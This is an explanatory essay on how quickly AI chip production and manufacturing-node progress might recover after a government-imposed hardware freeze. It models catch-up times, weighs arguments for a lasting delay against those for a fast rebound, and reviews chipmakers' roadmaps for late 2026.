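# How quickly chip output and node progress would rebound after a hardware freeze

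## What a hardware freeze would stop, and how catching up is measured

A hardware freeze is a binding halt or cap, lasting years, on making AI chips, on improving the manufacturing processes behind them, or on both. No government has yet imposed one across the industry. The idea comes from people who want to slow or pause advanced AI development and think hardware is the easiest place to do it. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models for almost nothing, whereas chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power suits regulation: inspectors can detect large installations, sellers can refuse a buyer, officials can count chips, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production. It lists changing the overall pace of AI progress as one use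 of such regulation.

The total effect of a temporary freeze depends heavily on what happens after it ends. If chipmakers need years to restart, a three-year freeze sets AI hardware back by more than three years. If they quickly return to the path they would otherwise have followed (the counterfactual trend), the freeze delays progress for a while and then its effect fades. People who disagree about this are often picturing different freezes or measuring recovery in different units.

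### From design to finished module

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPU are two current families. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design the chips and mostly leave production to others. Their engineers specify the circuit, simulate it and turn it into a physical layout for a specific node. A node is a generation of manufacturing process with a label such as "3 nm" or "2 nm", though the number no longer measures any length on the chip. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, and the early TPU generations came 15 to 27 months apart.

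Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab and starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating from a photomask, a kind of stencil, and other tools etch that pattern into the material underneath. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, first to form the transistors and then to add the metal wiring between them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

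The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and each weighs well over 150 tons. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power.

Not every chip on a finished wafer works. Contamination, temperature or a badly adjusted machine can ruin a chip at any step. If each of 500 steps succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, about 61 percent of chips would survive all of them. Raising each step's success rate to 99.99 percent would increase that share to about 95 percent. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Engineers raise it by finding and removing the causes of defects, a process called yield learning.

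A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and discards the bad ones. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one module using a method called CoWoS, the main form of advanced packaging. The finished module goes through a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages before it leaves for a server factory.

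Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these links. Epoch AI judged that in late 2025 the slowest was perhaps HBM. Some links also depend on AI demand much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, the processor wafers. The rest of the advanced logic went to phones, laptops and other products.

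### Four kinds of freeze

The mildest freeze is an output cap, which lets fabs go on making AI chips but not more per year than they already do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include production caps (Al Ramiah et al., 2025; Scher et al., 2025). A cap can be set at any level. One set at current output keeps production lines staffed and chemical and wafer suppliers in business, but firms that depend on expansion, such as fab builders and makers of lithography machines, would still lose many of their orders. If the cap limits the number of chips rather than total computing power, it also leaves room for each chip to get better.

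A production halt goes further and stops all new AI chips while research continues. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (Itay Knaan Harpaz, 2026) proposes halting the production and sale of new AI processors meant for training clusters. Existing chips would keep running, work on algorithms would go on, and governments could lift the halt in steps. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sketches a similar halt, in which monitors check that fabs make no chips specialized for AI. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a variant, a "hardwired" pause that would replace training chips with chips that can only run approved models.

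The effect of a production halt on each type of line would depend heavily on the 2025 shares. Fabs could keep making phone and laptop processors on the same nodes, so most advanced logic lines would still have work and their engineers could keep reducing defects. CoWoS lines would have almost no work. HBM lines would have nearly as little, although the companies that own them also sell ordinary memory and might convert some. The logic share has probably risen since 2025, which would make fabs somewhat more exposed than the 12 percent suggests. Harpaz would enforce the halt partly through export controls on EUV machines, which fabs also need for advanced phone chips. Those controls could hold back new nodes even without a ban on researching them.

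Under a node halt, governments would let fabs make as many chips as they liked on today's processes but not introduce a better process. No proposal for such a halt stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalog of hardware restrictions doesn't include one; the closest entry is export controls on fab equipment, which restrict who can build an advanced fab but let the most advanced producers keep improving. Chip designers could also keep improving chips under a node halt. Epoch AI attributes recent gains in AI chips mainly to better architecture, denser transistors and less precise arithmetic, and only density comes directly from the node. Most of the gains from lower precision have already been made, though, because common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

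A full shutdown stops both the plants and the process research. Krueger's separate proposal to dismantle the AI chip industry comes closest to this. Treaty drafts include parts of it. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete stop to new AI chips as a last resort, which they consider feasible because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. Shutting down everything at the leading edge would also cut off new phones and computers, so it is the hardest of the four to imagine governments sustaining for years.

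### Output, stock and node

Three different things can rebound after a freeze: the yearly output of AI chips, the installed stock of computing power, and the node.

Chips vary too much in computing power for a simple count to be very useful, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, which makes a million of Google's TPUv7 equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. Actual performance can differ from these specifications, and most of the estimates have a 90 percent interval spanning roughly a factor of two.

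Epoch AI found in October 2026 that, by this measure, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is 1.3 doublings a year, or one every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT coincided with the arrival of the H100. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

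This growth comes from both more chips and better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Raw performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If that rate still holds, better chips account for about half of today's 1.3 doublings and more chips for the other half.

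The installed stock is everything made so far and still in service. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled in a year, which implies that about 13 million were sold in 2025. Fewer were running, about 16 million if chips start operating one quarter after sale and about 12 million if they start two quarters after. Growth has stayed in the same range since, with Epoch AI putting the increase in computing capacity over a year at 2.6 times in November 2026.

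A freeze would affect stock and output differently. Suppose one had begun at the end of 2025 and lasted three years, and that output would otherwise have kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. Without the freeze, the stock would have grown from 20 million to about 345 million. Under an output cap, it would reach 60 million, because fabs would still add about 13 million a year. Under a production halt, it would stay at 20 million, less whatever wore out. At the end of the three years, yearly output under the cap would be about a sixteenth of its trend level, while the stock would be between a fifth and a sixth of its trend level.

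The stock also recovers later than output, because factories that have regained their trend rate still have not made the chips missing from earlier years. That shortfall soon shrinks relative to the stock, since when production grows 2.5 times a year, the latest two years make up about 84 percent of everything ever made. As long as growth stays this fast, the stock should return to trend within a few years of output.

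Node progress is most naturally measured by how much later a process enters volume production than it would have on the counterfactual trend, since a fab either makes chips in volume on a given process or does not. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the processors in leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 were made on TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm process families. An industry that came out of a freeze with those same processes could in principle bring its output of computing power back to trend by building many more fabs, but still reach the next node years late.

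### How long until output is back on trend

A freeze could have three broad outcomes. In a full catch-up, output grows faster than its pre-freeze trend until it returns to that trend, and yearly output is then what it would have been without the freeze. In a permanent delay equal to the freeze, growth resumes at its old rate from its old level, so after a three-year freeze, output in any later year is what it would otherwise have been three years earlier. In a delay longer than the freeze, output restarts late, restarts below its old level, or grows more slowly than before. Mixtures are also possible. For example, faster growth that ends before output has caught up would shorten the delay without removing it.

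Five quantities decide which of these happens. Let g be the growth of the trend and r the growth of output during the rebound, both in doublings a year. Let F be the length of the freeze in years and L the restart lag, the time between the end of the freeze and the return of output to its old level. The last quantity, d, covers the case in which factories resume steady growth from below the old level, and it counts the doublings of output lost. (When d is above zero, L runs only until growth resumes, and the climb back to the old level takes a further d/r years.)

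At a time T after the end of the freeze, the trend has risen by g(F + T) doublings since the freeze began. Actual output has been growing for only T − L years, from d doublings down, so it stands at r(T − L) − d. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the number of years needed to regain the trend:

T = (gF + rL + d) / (r − g)

If the trend is one doubling a year, the rebound rate is two doublings a year, the freeze lasts three years, the restart lag is one year and no output is lost, then T = (3 + 2 + 0) / (2 − 1) = 5 years. Eight years after the freeze began, the trend has risen by eight doublings, and output has also risen by eight, after four years of growth at two doublings a year.

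If output rebounds only at the trend rate (r = g), the denominator is zero and output never catches up. It stays F + L years behind the trend (four years in this example), plus another d/g years if it restarts from a lower level. If r is below g, the gap widens every year.

The time from the start of the freeze to recovery is F + T, which simplifies to (r(F + L) + d) / (r − g). This expression adds the freeze and the restart lag together, so a year spent getting factories running again delays recovery exactly as much as another year of freeze.

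The answer depends heavily on the rebound rate and on the trend it must exceed. The table gives T for a three-year freeze with a one-year restart lag and no lost output.

| Growth of output in the rebound | Years to regain a trend of 2× a year | Years to regain a trend of 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× a year | 9.2 | 33 |
| 4× a year | 5 | 8.8 |
| 6× a year | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 8× a year | 3 | 4.2 |

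At the growth rate of 2026, quadrupling output every year would still leave the industry below its trend for almost nine years. Output grew sixfold in 2023, but from a very small base. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips for the last quarter of 2022. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million. A small output is much easier to multiply by six, especially when fabs can switch some wafers from phones to AI, so the 2023 figure is weak evidence for what a large industry could do after a stop.

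The trend is also an assumption. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1 percent of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue. If the trend would have slowed even without a freeze, catching up with it is easier. With g at half a doubling a year and the other values as in the worked case, T falls from 5 years to 2.3. Some of the rebound's apparent success would then be due to the slower trend.

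The formula treats output as flat during the freeze, which suits a cap or a halt. In a node halt, output would keep growing, but more slowly, so the number of doublings missed should replace gF. For instance, if the lack of new nodes reduced growth by a third of a doubling a year, a three-year node halt would lose one doubling, while a three-year cap would lose four at today's growth rate.

### The learning curve

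Nothing in this arithmetic explains where r, L and d come from. Part of the answer lies in how manufacturers get better at what they make. In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. As a formula, the learning curve is

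C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, C₁ the cost of the first unit and b a measure of how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the percentage saved, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

In chipmaking, much of the saving comes from higher yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so raising yield from 50 to 80 percent cuts the cost of each working chip by more than a third.

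The kind of freeze matters because the curve ties progress to production. Assume, for illustration, a learning rate of 20 percent, and measure output in H100-equivalents (a stricter calculation would count wafers). Three years of trend growth from the end of 2025 would double cumulative output about four times and cut unit cost by 60 percent. Under an output cap, cumulative output would only triple, and unit cost would fall by 30 percent. Under a production halt, Q and unit cost would stay the same, provided that firms keep all their know-how. If they lose some of it, which economists call organizational forgetting, they restart from a point further back on the curve, with higher costs and fewer working chips per wafer. That loss appears as a larger d in the catch-up formula.

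## The case that a freeze would cause a lasting delay

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks in *Cruxes for overhang* whether an AI developer that pauses would later catch up or merely resume at its old rate. The group expects something in between. People who expect a hardware freeze to cause a lasting delay are more pessimistic about chipmaking. They think growth would at best return to its old rate, and would probably start late and from a lower level.

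No one author makes the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly writing about something else, such as a war over Taiwan or a rogue state trying to build dangerous AI. Put together, they amount to five premises:

1. The know-how for making advanced chips lives in teams that are at work, and a long stop breaks those teams up.
2. Suppliers depend on steady orders, and some would close or change business during a freeze.
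3. Yields improve only through production.
4. Each node builds on the one before it, so engineers cannot skip the work that a freeze postponed.
5. Capital and talent would not all return at once.

In the catch-up formula, lost know-how and missing suppliers lengthen the restart lag (L) and deepen the drop in output (d). A shortage of money and engineers slows growth during the rebound (r), which matters most. Suppose that after a three-year freeze, factories need two years to restart and then begin at half their old output. If they grow at the trend rate of 2.5 times a year, the industry stays 5.8 years behind permanently. If they quadruple output every year instead, they return to the trend about 13 years after the freeze ends. A late, weak restart therefore causes a permanent delay only if growth afterward is no faster than before, and anyone predicting such a delay has to explain why it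 wouldn't be.

### Teams and suppliers

AI researcher David Krueger's plan to dismantle the AI chip industry relies on chipmaking know-how being hard to reproduce. In *AI is not inevitable*, a November 2025 essay announcing his nonprofit, Evitable, he proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In April 2026 he argued that TSMC's knowledge is so specialized that no single employee has it, and only the company as a team can make the most advanced chips. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed against TSMC, though it has succeeded against other technology industries.

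The espionage record is decent evidence that outsiders cannot easily copy such knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how fast a team that already has it would lose it. Krueger suggests that governments might have to watch former industry workers in case they set up again in secret, a precaution that would make little sense if the knowledge disappeared when the company closed. He also puts Samsung and Intel only a few years behind TSMC, so a freeze would have to break up capable teams at three or more companies.

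Krueger went further in testimony to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons (transcribed by openparliament.ca), calling for an end to making the chips and to "building and maintaining the factories that produce them." He considers this more robust than technical checks on how people use chips. Ending maintenance is the part that matters most for recovery. A maintenance crew keeps an idle fab's clean rooms clean and its machines in working order. Without that upkeep, engineers reopening the fab would have to find out which tools still worked and replace the rest, and the suppliers might have closed too.

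Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford make a similar point about chip design in *Academia x Industry* (2026). They describe organizations that keep much of their expertise in engineers' heads, such as the workaround for a power problem on one node. Colleagues pick up fragments of it through mentoring and debugging. If a company disappeared, they warn, much of this knowledge would go with it. They propose writing it down in standard formats that AI tools can read. If chipmakers did that before a freeze, less would depend on keeping teams together, though the skills of a fab may be harder to write down than those of a design office.

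Older fabs have this problem too. According to *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023), running one takes a massive amount of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not written down. Mergers and an aging workforce have left fewer people with that skill, and some of them would retire during a freeze of several years.

A fab also needs constant deliveries from other companies. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said in a 2022 interview reported by NBC Bay Area that Chinese invaders could not operate TSMC's plant because it depends on the outside world, in real time, for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, chipmakers under Chinese control and without access to American machinery could not even maintain the equipment they had.

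Both sources describe an intact plant whose suppliers are in business but refuse to deliver. After a freeze, suppliers would be willing to deliver, but some might have gone out of business, and new ones might be slow to replace them. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, a former official of the American chip subsidy program recalls Taiwanese suppliers who welcomed new fabs in the United States but would not follow them until there was a third fab. Restarting fabs could face the same problem, with suppliers waiting for volume that the fabs cannot reach without suppliers. The parallel is loose, though, because the Taiwanese suppliers already had plants at home that could serve American customers.

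*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay Gwern wrote in about 2012 and later updated, describes a July 1993 explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made at least 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin for packaging memory chips. Spot prices for memory more than doubled within four weeks, and the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. But chipmakers identified plenty of substitutes within a week, and an analyst whom Gwern quotes blames other factors for the length of the shortage.

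### Yields and nodes

Gwern argues more broadly that governments could stall Moore's law, the long trend toward more transistors per chip at lower cost, by halting either research or fabs. The essay discusses this as a way to delay the emulation of human brains on computers. If all research ended, fabs could still get some savings from existing processes, but these would soon run out. If research continued but all the fabs were destroyed, the new knowledge would be "sterile" because engineers could make chips only by hand in small quantities, and each advance would make a batch more expensive.

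The claim about fabs relies on the learning curve, which Gwern calls one of the more robust observations in manufacturing. One of the essay's examples is an influential 1940s computer in which more than half of the 3,474 vacuum tubes were 6J6s, a cheap mass-market type. Its engineers had learned that tubes from large production runs were often more reliable than expensive ones sold as long-lasting.

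If chip yields improve with production volume, a halt stops that improvement, but this alone delays progress by no more than the length of the halt. A longer delay would require chipmakers to forget some of what they had learned, which economists have measured in other industries.

The premise about nodes applies similar reasoning to technology. Andy Grove, a former chief executive of Intel, made this argument in 2010 when he criticized American companies for moving production abroad. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* quotes him as saying that they had broken "the chain of experience" and warning that giving up today's commodity manufacturing can lock a country out of tomorrow's industries. Grove was describing one country falling behind others that kept going. In a worldwide freeze, no rival would pull ahead, but someone would still have to do the postponed work.

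Money may not speed that work up much. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, concerns a pause in training large AI models, but its argument extends to hardware. The author expects many inputs to AI progress to have "serial dependency trees," meaning steps that each need the result of an earlier one, so a company can't run them side by side however much it spends. One reader commented that if a large chip factory opens five years late, its owners can't make up the lost time the way software developers can.

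At least one proposal would explicitly stop work on nodes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would restrict research into better AI chip fabrication and more efficient chip designs, while letting fabs keep making AI chips under monitoring. This is close to a node halt with an added limit on chip design.

### Money and people

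Advanced fabs need investors who are confident of demand many years ahead. By Gwern's figures, a fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one for TSMC's planned 2028 node will cost more than $32 billion. Rakesh Kumar argued in Fortune (2025) that AI had saved the chip industry from a serious slump, because customers outside AI are reluctant to pay for more expensive chips. On that reasoning, a ban on AI chips would remove the buyers who finance new nodes, even if research on nodes stayed legal. However, phones, laptops and other products still used most advanced logic in 2025, so their buyers must have been paying for much of it.

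After a freeze, investment might return in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how investors who are unsure of their returns spend some money, see what it earns and then decide whether to spend more. Larger projects also take longer to complete. A freeze would add the worry that governments might impose another. But the slowdown that Epoch AI expected had not clearly arrived by late 2026, so investors seem to be less cautious during a boom. Gwern's essay also repeats forecasts from around 2011 that new fabs would stop paying for themselves sometime between 2014 and 2025, but chipmakers kept building them.

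The LessWrong post predicts that a pause would also draw fewer people into the field. One reader objected that a pause would put people off only if it lasted five years or more and the whole world expected it to continue. The reader added that existing commitments would keep hardware research going for the first few years. The objection seems plausible for students choosing a career, but an engineer on an idle HBM line has a more immediate reason to leave.

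Gwern's best evidence that a disruption can cause a lasting delay comes from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a hub with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity, and shipments did not recover until September 2012. Gwern forecast that prices would then go back to halving every year, without falling faster to make up for the lost time, even though research had continued in the meantime. Even this forecast was too optimistic, since it predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014 and the actual figure was 33. At Backblaze, an online backup company, the cost per gigabyte did not return to its September 2011 level until two years later.

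Output recovered within a year but progress stayed below trend for much longer, as believers in a lasting delay would expect. The floods were probably only part of the cause of the slowdown. Mergers had weakened competition by reducing the industry to three manufacturers, and buyers were moving from PCs to tablets. Backblaze's costs were still falling unusually slowly between 2015 and 2017, long after the effects of any flood damage should have ended.

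### From newcomers to incumbents

The longest estimates are for countries that would have to build their own AI chip supply chain. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that replicating the existing one would probably take more than a decade, even for technologically advanced countries, because it rests on decades of innovation and investment and includes steps that only one company can perform. The essay presents its ideas as a first draft. Scher and colleagues write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it would take to develop superintelligence. Both estimates are judgments rather than calculations, and they are not independent, since both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

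Each describes a country that starts with little, and Scher and colleagues assume that other governments would try to stop it. After a freeze, TSMC would still own its buildings, machines and process records. It could call back former staff, and its suppliers and customers would want it to succeed. The decade would apply to TSMC only if the freeze took away most of these advantages, so that staff were gone for good, machines were beyond repair, and crucial suppliers such as ASML were out of business or unable to build their products.

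Under an output cap, none of that would happen. A production halt might cause some of it in packaging and HBM lines, but much less in fabs that kept making phone chips. Only a full shutdown that lasted for years without maintenance, as in Krueger's testimony, would leave incumbents close to a newcomer's position. They would then be worse off in one respect, because a newcomer today can try to hire people who work in a running fab, while after a worldwide shutdown no leading-edge fab would be running.

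Some of the same authors expect a much faster recovery where capacity survives. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on yearly chip production, partly because a country could use spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. Gwern thought that if attackers hit the fabs in one country and its neighbors, progress would be delayed by years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere and expand the remaining plants.

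### What the view predicts

If the premises hold, companies that stopped production for a few years should have restarted with clearly lower yields or higher unit costs than when they stopped, and longer stops should have done more damage. Intact but idle plants should take well over a year to regain their old output, usually because they lack staff or suppliers. A chipmaker that paused work on a node should need about as long to finish it as it would have before the pause, even with a larger budget. Other industries that stopped and restarted, some of which AI Impacts has surveyed, should have grown no faster after the restart than before the stop.

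The clearest prediction for AI chips is that, once production restarted, the computing power of the chips sold each year would grow by at most a factor of 2.5 a year.

The view also implies that the type of freeze matters greatly. An output cap should do the least harm to know-how and suppliers. A node halt should delay new nodes by about its own length while yields on current processes keep improving. A full shutdown should cause a delay longer than the shutdown itself, and the extra delay should rise steeply with the shutdown's length, because teams and suppliers that survive one idle year may not survive four.

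## The case that chipmaking would catch up quickly

The more optimistic view of chipmaking starts from the compute overhang argument, a common objection to pausing AI. If governments forbid companies to train larger models but leave chipmakers alone, chips keep getting better and cheaper. Companies can then train much larger models as soon as the pause ends, and progress that would have been gradual arrives in one jump. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, explains why people who fear AI might consider this worse than no pause. Gradual progress lets researchers find and fix problems in relatively simple systems, but after a jump they could face a system far more powerful than any they have studied.

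A hardware freeze is supposed to prevent an overhang by stopping chip production too. AI Impacts notes that the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make computing power more expensive, which a halt on chipmaking would do.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to see how much the growth of hardware matters. Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Its total computing power, K, grows at a steady rate G whatever regulators do. If the company starts τ months late, it has more computing power at each stage of the work than it would have had on time, and so needs a smaller share of it for capability research:

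x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ is the share the company would normally use and u is the number of months since it started. Gan calls this the replay identity. In the paper's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months and x₀ is one half, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with a one-year delay, using an eighth of its computing power.

It could also keep using half and move faster. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, and that the final stretch of AI development would take 18 months without a pause. On those assumptions, the late company would need only about 11 months and finish five months behind schedule instead of twelve.

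Gan stops the growth of computing power in one case, a 12-month pause used to fit the model to a forecast by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Development then follows its original path exactly a year late. In this scenario, hardware growth during a one-year pause therefore allows about seven months of catching up. A production halt would eliminate all of that catch-up, while an output cap would eliminate only part of it.

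### Idle plants in place of stockpiled chips

The jump might still come, but from further up the supply chain. A production halt would leave no stockpile of unused chips, but it might leave idle fabs and packaging lines, and finished designs for better chips. The case for a quick rebound rests on this extension of the overhang argument and on what chipmakers report about their factories and plans.

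According to this argument, chipmakers have already specified the next few nodes, so they know what to build. Their buildings and machines survive the freeze, and their computers still hold the process recipes, the settings for each of the hundreds of manufacturing steps. Customers who have waited for years will pay for as many chips as the industry can make. Repeating a step someone has already worked out also costs less than discovering it.

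A sudden end to the freeze would make the rebound sharper. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected that progress in countries outside the pause would create pressure to lift it as soon as possible, which would make a gradual exit difficult. That pressure would be weaker if every country with an advanced fab took part.

### Plants, recipes and customers

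An intact idle fab would save its owner the time needed to build a new one. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, SemiWiki reported.

TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. At its second Arizona fab, the building was complete and workers were installing the machines. If a freeze allowed construction to continue, plants like this one could be ready when it ended.

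Chipmakers can also move machines between nodes. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm production and sharing capacity among the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. Lines that made phone chips during a freeze could presumably switch to AI processors in a similar way.

But surviving plants would mainly shorten the delay before production restarts. Reopening every line that existed at the start of a three-year halt would only bring output back to its old level, and by then the trend would be about 16 times higher. Processor wafer production has some slack, because AI processors could displace phone chips. CoWoS packaging and HBM memory lines have no such slack, because AI already takes nearly all of their output. A quick return to trend would therefore require companies to build many packaging and memory lines during the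 freeze, while they were not allowed to sell AI chips.

The best evidence that chipmaking recipes can be transferred is that TSMC keeps copying them to new fabs. It is adding 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. The overseas fabs cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 4 percentage points over the next several years. But TSMC can staff new fabs with engineers from fabs that already run the process, which it could not do after a full shutdown.

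A criminal case hints that people can carry away at least part of a recipe. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted three people in 2025 for allegedly stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process to help Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker, compete for orders. Tokyo Electron found no evidence that the company itself was involved, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review*.

The premise about customers has the most support, at least in a boom. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said in October 2026 that demand still far exceeded supply and customers kept asking for more. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. In mid-2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover nearly two years of that spending.

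A production halt would cut into that income. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors as well as ordinary server chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. When an analyst asked about the timetable for more fabs in Arizona, Wei said it would depend on the market. AI Impacts adds that progress in AI attracts revenue, investment and talent, which lead to further progress. A freeze would weaken that loop, so some of the expected demand might never appear. But companies could keep earning money from the chips they already had, and a long shortage might make them more eager to buy.

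### Roadmaps in late 2026

Chipmakers publish plans for new nodes several years ahead. Below 2 nm, TSMC names its nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, so A14 is its 1.4 nm node. Many of the later plans depend on High-NA EUV, a newer ASML machine with wider optics that prints finer detail.

TSMC (2026) announced in April that A14 would enter production in 2028, followed in 2029 by A13, a slightly smaller version of A14, and A12, which supplies power through the back of the chip. A16, the first TSMC node with this kind of power supply, was due to be ready in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC expected volume production of A16 only in 2027 because of its customers' schedules, and that Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028.

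Samsung's 1.4 nm node is now due in 2029, and 1 nm-class nodes are to follow from 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*. Leong (2026) reported in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* that Samsung and TSMC both committed to High-NA EUV lithography in September 2026. TSMC will start using it in 2030, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 and A11 as the most likely nodes. TSMC and ASML also want to replace today's 6-inch photomasks with 12-inch ones. According to Huang (2026) in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*, a pilot line is due in 2031 and full readiness in 2033.

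| Step | Volume production | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 (2 nm) | Since late 2025 | Demonstrated, output still rising |
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | Demonstrated, awaiting customers' products |
| Intel 14A | 2027–2028 (first use of High-NA) | In development |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | In development, with working test chips |
| TSMC A13 and A12 | 2029 | Planned as extensions of A14 |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | 2029 | Planned |
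| TSMC's first High-NA node | 2030 or later | Planned only |
| Samsung 1 nm class | 2030 or later | Planned only |
| High-NA with 12-inch masks | 2033 | Planned only |

A14 is the most advanced node for which TSMC has reported test results. In July 2026 its test chips reached close to 90 percent of device performance, presumably relative to the target, and a 256-megabit memory array had a yield close to 90 percent. Trial production is due in 2027. For nodes beyond A14, TSMC reported only "exploratory studies" in its annual report for 2025, though it had begun developing lithography for High-NA machines. TSMC also works with outside institutes such as imec in Belgium.

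A roadmap lists targets, and a company can set targets for a node before it knows how to make it. The premise that the next nodes are already specified is therefore much stronger for A16 than for any node planned for 2030.

### What a freeze starting now would leave ready

If a freeze began at the end of 2026, A16 would be TSMC's only finished node not yet in volume production, and it amounts to about one year of progress. A14 would be partly complete. Wei says that developing such a node, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." A14 would have about two years to go, so roughly 60 to 70 percent of that time would have passed.

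Chipmakers can catch up on nodes only if their engineers keep working during the freeze or work faster after it. If all research stopped for three years and then resumed at its old speed, the A14 node would arrive three years late. Engineers would not have to repeat work done before the freeze, but this would not shorten the delay, because chipmakers would have had that work without a freeze too.

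If a halt stopped production but not research, engineers could keep developing new nodes. By the end of 2029 they could in principle have finished A14, A13 and A12, about three years of node progress. Companies could then equip their new lines for the latest of these nodes. This assumes that engineers can perfect a node on test wafers, without the experience of making it in volume. A longer halt would probably yield less progress per year, because the nodes after 2029 need new machines and masks, and suppliers would have to invest in them while expecting few sales.

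Even a full set of nodes would add only a little to the output of computing power. A14 should run 10 to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20 percent more onto the same area. It would therefore provide about 1.4 times as much computing power per unit of area or electricity. That is half a doubling, compared with the roughly four doublings of output that the trend adds in three years.

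If a three-year halt in node progress left output half a doubling behind trend, chipmakers could make up the difference by producing more chips. Output would return to trend in about three years if it grew 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and in nine months if it grew fourfold a year.

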